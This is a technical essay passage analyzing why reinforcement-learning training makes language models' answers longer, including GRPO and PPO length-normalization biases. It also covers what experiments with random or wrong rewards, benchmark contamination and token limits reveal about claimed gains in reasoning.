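### One group worked by hand

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question. The correct one has 200 tokens, and the wrong ones have 100, 400 and 1,000. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The weight on each token is then:

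| Answer | Neither division | Standard deviation only | Length only | Both, as in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.75 | +1.73 | +0.00375 | +0.00866 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.25 | −0.577 | −0.00250 | −0.00577 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.25 | −0.577 | −0.000625 | −0.00144 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.577 | −0.00025 | −0.000577 |

(Only comparisons within a column matter here, because a developer can rescale a whole column by changing the step size.)

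Dividing by length gives all three wrong answers the same total penalty, so each token in the 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the 100-token answer gets. Without the division, every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty, and the longest answer gets ten times the total penalty of the shortest.

Even a light penalty discourages an answer, so it isn't obvious that this makes answers longer. The effect depends on how the update changes the model's chance of stopping. Suppose that once the model has gone wrong, it has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at each token, so its wrong answers average 500 tokens, as these three do. Penalizing an answer makes stopping at its end less likely, but it also makes continuing at each earlier token less likely. For an answer of L tokens with a per-token weight w, the net push towards stopping is w × (1 − L/500).

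The bracket equals 0.8 for the 100-token answer, 0.2 for the 400-token answer and −1.0 for the 1,000-token answer. Without the division by length, the three pushes cancel:

−0.25 × (0.8 + 0.2 − 1.0) = 0

With the division, they don't:

(−0.0025 × 0.8) + (−0.000625 × 0.2) + (−0.00025 × −1.0) = −0.0019

The result is negative, so the model becomes less likely to stop and its wrong answers get longer. This happens because the short answer's penalty for stopping outweighs the long answer's penalty for continuing. For correct answers of varying length, the signs reverse and the division makes the answers shorter. Both effects assume that the model can behave differently when it is failing than when it is succeeding, which is plausible because hard problems look different from easy ones.

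Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every weight in the group by the same number, 2.31, so it can't favor long answers over short ones within a group. It changes how much each question counts. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the weights. If 1 or 15 of the 16 are right, it roughly quadruples them. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get more influence, which could affect length only indirectly.

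Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the argument about length doesn't account for the sum in the formula, which gains terms as the answer grows. A long answer's total penalty doesn't shrink, but the worked group already allows for this. The imbalance arises because GRPO spreads that total over more tokens in a longer answer. Fatemi and colleagues agree that GRPO encourages longer answers when the advantage is negative. Their proof shows that penalizing an answer makes its final token less likely, but it leaves out the opposite effect on all the earlier tokens.

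### What happened when researchers removed the divisions

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by removing both divisions and dividing by a fixed constant instead. They named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", and compared it with ordinary GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Under both algorithms, answers lengthened as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, whereas with Dr. GRPO the growth in length levelled off too. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers while maintaining accuracy.

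The bias therefore seems to explain part of the growth, mainly the late part that brought little reward. It can't explain the early growth, which occurred without the bias. The early growth could mean that longer reasoning was helping, as DeepSeek believed. But the researchers used DeepSeek's R1 template, which suits Qwen models badly, so some of the early growth could be recovery from a poor start.

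Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast with Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, the model's accuracy and the length of its answers rose together, which looks like long reasoning emerging from training. Dr. GRPO curbed the increase in length. In both experiments they removed the two divisions together, so the results don't show how much each contributed, but the arithmetic suggests that the division by length caused the longer answers.

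Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number puzzle Countdown and plotted the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. Under GRPO, correct answers lengthened only slightly, while wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. A simpler procedure that made correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely produced the same pattern. When the researchers trained only on correct answers, the model's wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones.

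Most of the growth in length was in failed attempts, and it appeared only when the model also trained on its failures. Samineni and colleagues attribute it to giving every token equal credit and dividing by length. But they did not remove the length division on its own, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training on wrong answers lengthens responses than that the division does.

A selection effect may also have contributed, because as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may call for longer attempts. The model trained only on correct answers reached 53.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so its remaining failures would have included more easy problems. This effect is less likely to explain Dr. GRPO's shorter wrong answers, because the two algorithms in that comparison had similar accuracy.

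### The same bias in other algorithms

Rising length in runs that did not use GRPO does not rule out the training objective as a cause. Many of these runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method whose formula does not divide by answer length. But Liu and colleagues checked five popular PPO code bases (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all of them do divide by it. This discrepancy between formula and code existed before GRPO.

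Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried over the habit of dividing by length from pretraining. It is harmless there because software packs the text into pieces of a fixed length, but answers in reinforcement learning vary in length. The growing answers in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's results, are therefore weaker independent evidence than they appeared to be.

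PPO can also favor length through a setting called λ. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the sum of the changes in this prediction from that token onwards, with a change k tokens later weighted by λ^k. As Shen and colleagues explain, setting λ to 1 gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, while lower values reduce the noise but add bias from the critic's errors. A common value is 0.95.

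Fatemi and colleagues worked out what this does to long answers. Suppose the critic's prediction hardly changes until the program delivers the reward at the end, and let D be the difference between the reward and the critic's last prediction. A token k places before the end then has an advantage of about 0.95^k × D. Over a long answer, these add up to about D/(1 − 0.95), or 20D, whatever the length. If the code averages over the answer's T tokens, the result is:

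average loss ≈ −20D / T

If D is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues concluded that PPO favors longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At λ = 1 this dependence on length disappears, but errors in the critic's predictions accumulate over the answer.

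The argument has a gap, because training adjusts token probabilities, and a low loss on long answers doesn't by itself make the model more likely to write them. But λ gives a more direct reason to expect the same result. When λ is 0.95, about 95% of the penalty for a failed answer falls on its last 60 tokens, which include the decision to stop. The thousands of earlier decisions to keep going get almost none of it, so the model mainly learns not to stop there.

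To test the idea, the researchers used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had never solved. Every answer got a reward of −0.5. The answers lengthened and the loss fell. The falling loss proves little, since by the formula it would fall if answers lengthened for any reason. The lengthening is more informative because no answer was ever right, so the model could not have been discovering that longer reasoning works. But this was one small model on four problems, and it had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output.

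GRPO can't produce this particular effect, because it gets no signal from a group in which every answer fails. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on unsolvable problems, only the KL penalty still influenced training, and the shortest answers became shorter.

### Two results that seem to conflict

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO, removed a length bias and saw answers get longer. They worked with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. GSPO's updates also divide by answer length. Their version, LUSPO, cancels that division by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. It keeps the division by the standard deviation.

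On held-out problems, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 3,940 tokens when it was trained with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy was also higher with LUSPO. The smaller model averaged 41.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 37.3% with GSPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues explain this by which answers dominate the update. Dividing by length favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. They argue that these two effects roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias does not have a very significant effect. GSPO clips whole answers, and with its usual settings it discards more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the division favors the short ones.

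They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text, changing only the loss between runs. Its answers got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the two losses differ in their ratios as well as in how much they clip.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, seem to deny that GRPO has a length bias at all. They conclude that it lengthens answers "when and only when" correct answers are longer than wrong ones. Their argument counts tokens. A finished answer has one end marker, and every other token continues the text, so rewarding an answer mostly rewards continuing. They measure the pressure to lengthen as:

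Φ = Σᵢ Aᵢ|oᵢ| = Gσ(average correct length − average wrong length)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the group worked out above, Φ is 4 × 0.433 × (200 − 500), or about −520, which means pressure toward shorter answers. Since the advantages average zero, Φ is also G times the covariance between advantage and length, which is Price's equation again with length as the trait.

However, the formula that Han and colleagues call GRPO follows DAPO, a later variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same divisor. The formula that Liu and colleagues criticized instead divides by the length of each answer.

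Putting that division back changes the pressure in their calculation to −2 Σᵢ Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, which depends on the average of 1/length instead of average length. A few very short wrong answers can therefore reverse the direction of the pressure. Suppose the three wrong answers had 100, 100 and 1,300 tokens. They would still average 500 tokens, compared with 200 for the correct one, but the pressure would be to lengthen. The "only when" in Han and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't hold for the original GRPO.

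| Work | Algorithm | Divides by each answer's length | Divides by standard deviation | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GRPO | Yes | Yes | Keeps rising after reward slows |
| Liu and colleagues | Dr. GRPO | No | No | Rises with reward, then levels off |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | GSPO | Yes | Yes | Shorter than with LUSPO |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | LUSPO | No | Yes | About 1.5 times as long as with GSPO |
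| Han and colleagues | GRPO with DAPO's averaging | No | Yes | Should rise only if correct answers are longer |

Given these differences, the results are mostly compatible. Dividing by answer length favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, so removing it can make the average answer longer or shorter, depending on whether correct or wrong answers contribute more to the update. Without the division, changes in length depend on whether longer or shorter answers earn more reward.

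The studies disagree about how much the bias matters in ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues found a clear effect on wrong answers, while Liu, Yin and colleagues thought it minor. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, offer a possible explanation. They compared GRPO's averaging with DAPO's and kept the division by the standard deviation in both, which tests the length division more cleanly than Dr. GRPO does. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than correct ones.

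That base model's answers to the same question varied widely in length, with a standard deviation 1.10 times their mean. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning, was 0.45. The more the lengths vary, the more unequal the weights become. If this explains the gap, the bias should matter most in zero RL, which starts from a base model. But Nohara and colleagues also found GRPO's averaging unstable on the base model, and that instability could account for some of the gap.

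Nobody outside DeepSeek can easily run this comparison on R1-Zero. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek released the weights of R1 but not the training code or data.

### Length as evidence of deliberation

Even if answers grow only because longer ones earn more reward, the growth doesn't show what the extra text contributes. The extra text might be a useful check, more steps of ordinary algebra, or a habit that happened to accompany success.

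Accuracy can also rise while answers get shorter. This happened in the planted-word experiment, although a tight token limit was partly responsible. Liu, Yin and colleagues provide a better comparison. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GSPO on questions about charts, diagrams and science, its answers became much shorter and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 43.6%. When they added competition mathematics to the training data, the same algorithm made the answers longer, and the average score was again 43.6%.

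Fatemi and colleagues deliberately shortened answers by adding a second phase of reinforcement learning on a small set of problems that the model could solve at least sometimes. Accuracy held steady or improved. They also cite earlier studies in which answers became shorter at the start of training with no loss of accuracy.

Length and accuracy can also fall together. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by collecting answers to 512 questions at a time and making several updates from them, so the later updates used answers from an outdated version of the model. Length and test scores both declined. When they collected new answers for every update, length rose steadily and scores remained stable. Falling length can therefore mean that a model has become more efficient or that its training is going wrong.

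Nohara and colleagues then used length penalties of different strengths to produce models with a wide range of average answer lengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% with no penalty, when they averaged more than 12,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length.

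They also found that the extra length helped somewhat even where accuracy fell. When they sampled each question many times, the most common answer was right more often for the models that wrote more. But these models' individual answers also varied more around the most common one, which cancelled the benefit for anyone who sampled only once. So the extra text wasn't just padding, but average accuracy is a poor measure of what it contributed.

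Rewarding partial progress can make answers longer and less accurate. Han and colleagues propose a method that uses a second language model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that training can treat the text before the mistake more favorably. In their preferred version, which gives this text no extra reward, answers averaged 1,506 tokens and accuracy was 65.7%. When they rewarded this text as highly as a correct answer, average length rose to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 64.0%. They suspect that the model was stretching out the safe early steps before reaching the hard part.

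Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over 1,000 training steps, and its accuracy improved greatly. But the model already showed some reflection and verification by step 10, before most of the growth. Xie and colleagues concluded that length alone is not a valid measure of training progress.

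Hard problems produce both long answers and mistakes, so the usual finding that wrong answers are longer across a benchmark doesn't show that a longer attempt at a given problem is more likely to fail. Fatemi and colleagues found that, on MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that writes much shorter answers, averaged 529 and 1,107.

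The same distinction matters for Han and colleagues' condition, which compares answers to the same question. In their experiments, answers lengthened under GRPO even with DAPO's averaging. If their analysis is right, longer attempts at a given question must have tended to succeed more often, whether or not this held across questions. Readers can't check this because the training plots show only one average length for all answers.

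### How token limits distort the picture

As in the planted-word experiment, a low limit on answer length favors short answers even if their reasoning is no better, because unfinished answers count as wrong. Some developers also penalize length directly. Liu, Yin and colleagues, for example, subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward as an answer approached the limit.

A length limit also changes how GRPO penalizes long wrong answers. Suppose the group above had a limit of 500 tokens. GRPO would divide the longest wrong answer's penalty by 500 instead of 1,000, which doubles the weight on each token. The answer would also be cut off before its end marker, so the update would discourage continuing but not stopping. Han and colleagues note that cut-off answers hold back lengthening in GRPO for similar reasons. Raising the limit could therefore make answers longer with no change in how well the model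 reasons.

Accuracy can rise simply because more answers finish. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Its average score on held-out problems, based mainly on the share of tests its programs passed, rose from 0.487 to 0.884. But many answers early in training ran out of tokens, and Plesner and colleagues say they can't fully separate better programming from better formatting.

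The token limit used for testing can also distort results. To check whether the models with the longest answers scored badly only because they were hitting the 32,000-token limit, Nohara and colleagues doubled it to 64,000. The decline remained. Most of the answers that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, which suggests that they were not about to finish when they reached the first.

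### Checks for claims based on length

A developer who offers growing answers as evidence of learned deliberation can test the simpler explanations in three ways.

1. **Repeat the training with a different normalization.** Replacing the division by each answer's length with a fixed constant, and changing nothing else, tests the length bias directly. A separate run can remove the division by the standard deviation. Developers who use PPO need to check the code as well as the formula, and also try λ = 1. If the growth disappears while accuracy stays the same, the extra length was not needed for the improvement. Reports on large runs such as Ring-Zero should at least state which version of the loss they used.
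2. **Plot correct and wrong answers separately.** The comparison should use the same questions at every checkpoint, and compare correct and wrong answers to each question before averaging. Otherwise the wrong answers will come from harder and harder questions as the model improves. Growth mainly in wrong answers points to the objective, whereas growth in correct answers to the same questions is harder to explain that way.
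3. **Vary the token limit.** Training at two or more limits shows whether the length curve depends on the cutoff, and testing with a higher limit shows whether an improvement consists mostly of answers that now finish. Each checkpoint's results should include the share of answers cut off, because a change in that share can move both length and accuracy.

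## Training with rewards that carry no information

A more direct test of what the reward contributes is to remove the information it carries about behavior and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Animal psychologists do this with a yoked control. One rat gets food whenever it presses a lever. A second rat, in its own box, gets the same amount of food at the same moments, whatever it is doing, so only the first rat can get food by pressing. If the second rat ends up pressing just as often, perhaps because food makes rats more active, the link between pressing and food did not cause the change.

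The closest equivalent for a language model is to flip a coin for each answer and use the result as the reward. The questions, the algorithm and the number of updates stay the same, but the reward does not depend on which answers are right.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it had started at 49.4%:

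| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| A particular wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| A coin landing heads | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Only the coin-flip reward is comparable to the yoked rat's, because neither depends on the learner's behavior. The box reward favors a particular format. The wrong-answer reward still carries some information, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and Shao and colleagues suspect that it reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

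A strict yoked control would also match the number of rewards, which a coin flip does not. But the number seems to matter little. Shao and colleagues gave rewards with probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, and every version eventually gained 15 to 20 points. With groups of 16 answers, a probability of 0.1% leaves about 98% of groups with no reward, so the model learns nothing from them. When the probability was zero, the model did not change.

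The gains were smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards clearly helped more than the others, which changed scores by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

The researchers then repeated the training on eight other models. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. But Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when rewards were random or went to wrong answers, and OLMo-2 improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. From a single model, the researchers could have concluded that the content of the reward was essential (OLMo-2) or that it hardly mattered (Qwen2.5-Math).

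### A habit that coin flips strengthened

Shao and colleagues also followed one particular behavior, which they call code reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. No software ran this code, so the model wrote the supposed output as well. Even so, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

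Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, nearly half of the total gain. Under correct rewards, code use also rose at first, then fell as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate.

To test whether code contributed to the improvement, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so code helped only a model that was already good at it. The researchers also withheld rewards from answers that contained Python. This eliminated the gain from the box reward, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code was therefore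 not the only habit involved, and the researchers suggest that the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

This is a close precedent for claims about reflection. The model already had the habit of reasoning in code, and random rewards were enough to strengthen it. A developer who had run only the training with correct rewards would have seen code use and accuracy rise sharply together, and might well have claimed that rewarding correct answers had taught the model to reason in code. A rise in the use of "wait" could also be an existing habit that training strengthened.

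### Why coin flips might do anything

Random rewards should have no effect on average. An answer's advantage depends only on a coin flip, so the update is as likely to make the answer less probable as more probable. This is true even when a good model's rewarded answers are mostly correct, because its penalized answers are mostly correct too.

Even when the reward carries no information, each update still moves the model's weights in some direction, and after hundreds of updates they may be far from where they started. This does not explain why the changes so often raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores.

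Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability, usually 20%. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.5. Once it rises above 0.6, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so random rewards tend to bring it back. Below 0.4, the opposite happens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks increases. It still blocks further decreases if the probability falls below 0.68. Clipping therefore favors tokens that the model already strongly prefers.

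When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain over 650 steps. However, they found that training without clipping was erratic and that some runs improved a great deal by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment several times with and without clipping, using nearly the same settings. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping also never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger part averages out to zero over many updates while a small push in a constant direction adds up. The repeated runs are more persuasive, and they suggest that clipping isn't necessary for the gain. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious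 Rewards* nevertheless presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues offered an alternative based on how often the model is already right. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have few wrong answers to reinforce. For a group of G answers of which n are correct, they calculate the expected damage, meaning the advantage that correct answers lose when random rewards replace accurate ones:

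expected damage = n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, so this "damage" is the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given them. It is also 1.75 if 2 of the 16 are correct, yet weak models rarely benefit from random rewards. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

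### Whether the model had seen the test

Another possible explanation is benchmark contamination. If the test problems were in the model's training data, random rewards might make the model better at recalling answers without making it better at mathematics.

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could complete the rest word for word:

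| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: problems completed exactly (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: problems completed exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (high-school competition problems) | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Because the truncated problems were missing an essential part of the question, these results are strong evidence that the model had memorized much of MATH-500.

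Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the effect of random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems that combined random numbers in 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems, eventually beyond the model's best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which shrank as the problems got longer. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

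Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment does not establish this, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They were pure calculation, with answers such as 6490.42220471333, so changes in style that help with word problems might not help much here. The researchers also replaced the usual all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit for close answers. The evidence for contamination would be much stronger if random rewards had failed on new problems that otherwise resembled MATH-500.

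Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with wrong-answer rewards. They measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They then copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 18 to 20 reproduced much of the accuracy gain, and the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that the middle layers retrieve a memorized answer and the later ones adapt to it. They also reported that strengthening or weakening certain neurons in these layers raises or lowers performance on contaminated problems.

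These results help locate the change, but they are less convincing evidence of what it is. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a problem the model had learned to solve would also meet that definition. They chose Minerva as one of their two main contaminated test sets because its scores had shifted so much, yet Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized it. Also, a correct answer should become more probable whether a model recalls it or works it out.

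Contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a gain under random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not improve as much under these rewards as a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps before its training broke down. They took this as evidence that memorization did not cause the gain. But they also say that the distilled model's base and teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so memorization could still have contributed.

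### Whether the starting score was too low

Some of the gain may come from how Shao and colleagues measured the starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a group of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understate how well the base model did before training. They say reinforcement learning should at least beat improvements that require no training, such as a better prompt.

In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that a prompt full of irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. That would put the base model at about 68.8%. Measured from that score, random rewards added only 2.0 points and correct rewards added 9.7, while the box reward lowered the score by 5.6.

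Those figures may be too harsh. The trained models were tested with the default prompt and might also have scored higher with another one, and a better test might raise every score by the same amount, before and after training. A reader made this objection on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Chandak and colleagues, who wrote the post, agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models in the same way.

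Wu and colleagues did some of this retesting and, like Liu and colleagues, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without its official template. The apparent gains from reinforcement learning mostly brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template before that training.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran an experiment that appeared not to replicate the effect. They used random rewards, for which the true gradient is zero, to check how faithfully different algorithms follow that gradient. Algorithms that follow it closely left performance unchanged, as they should. But according to Chen, Li and colleagues, Oertell's team used different training questions, a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate. With a learning rate that low, a model would drift much less in the same number of steps, so the two sets of results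 aren't directly comparable.

### Two checkpoints with the same answers and the same coin flips

In all these experiments, each model trained on its own answers. A stronger model may therefore improve more because its answers are better, or because it responds differently to the same answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Probe with Participation Trophies* with a stricter kind of yoking.

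They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other came after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned rewards to the answers at random. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets. For a given set, the two learners received identical answers with identical rewards. They also started with the same adapter weights, a small set of added parameters that were the only ones the training changed. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the results on 200 other problems:

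| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

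The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other learner from either set of answers. Both learners received the same answers and the same rewards, so neither better answers nor luck in which answers earned rewards can explain the difference. The account by Chen, Li and colleagues therefore can't be a complete explanation, because it depends on how many wrong answers happen to earn rewards. The quality of the answers may still matter, since both learners gained more from the answers the mid-training checkpoint had written.

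Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average across 16 runs. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each, so the row shows that a large gain is possible but not that it is typical. The comparison between the last two rows depends less on a single run. Without the best run in each, the mid-training checkpoint still gained 11.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint 2.3.

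The experiment also counts against the idea that random rewards only help a model recall test answers. Mao and colleagues generated the problems themselves, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions. However, OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar grade-school problems, so the mid-training checkpoint was more familiar with this type of problem. Clipping also looks unnecessary here. It never occurred in the 27,500 updates of an earlier set of 55 runs, but some models trained with random rewards still improved.

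Mao and colleagues also trained many OLMo-2 checkpoints in the usual way, on their own answers. Very early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. This gain didn't last, and across 12 mid-training checkpoints the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, exceeding 10 points at only three.

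Mao and colleagues say their results measure reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. One of their experiments suggests that a model can improve without solving any problems during training. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. With coin-flip rewards, a late mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no test score in any of the 32 runs rose above 23%.

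A model can't learn arithmetic from nonsense questions and coin-flip rewards, so the training must have made it better at using something it already had. The instruction seems to have determined what that was. It could have been arithmetic skill or something as simple as getting to the answer quickly. The model had only 96 tokens for each answer, and the scoring program checked several places for the final number, so tidier writing could have raised the score. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial.

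### How far the control reaches

When random rewards produce most of a gain, a developer can't credit that gain to rewarding correct answers, at least for that model and benchmark. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of what the information in the correct rewards added, but it is still rough, because the two kinds of training may improve a model in different ways. For example, code use eventually fell under correct rewards but not under random ones.

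Correct rewards can still teach a model something. On Wu's new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, correct rewards added about 75 points more than random rewards did. *Mirage or Method?* finds that surprising results from uninformative rewards depend on whether the base model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k.

This is why Shao and colleagues urge researchers to test several model families. They tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. One uses the model's majority vote as the answer key, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but usually failed on Llama and OLMo-2. The choice of training questions can also matter. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when it trained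 on mathematics, but did little for its score on MATH when it trained on general chat prompts.

A random-reward run that shows no gain can also mislead, because the large gains in OLMo-2 appeared in only some runs. Mao and colleagues calculate that even if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 37%. A single run with no gain is therefore very weak evidence that random rewards cannot improve a model.

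To apply this control to reflection, a researcher would train several copies of a base model with correct rewards and several with random ones, then count how often each copy revises its work. Measuring accuracy can't replace this count, because random rewards might make "wait" more common without raising accuracy, or raise accuracy through some other habit, as they did with writing code.

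## Whether the apparent self-correction improves the answer

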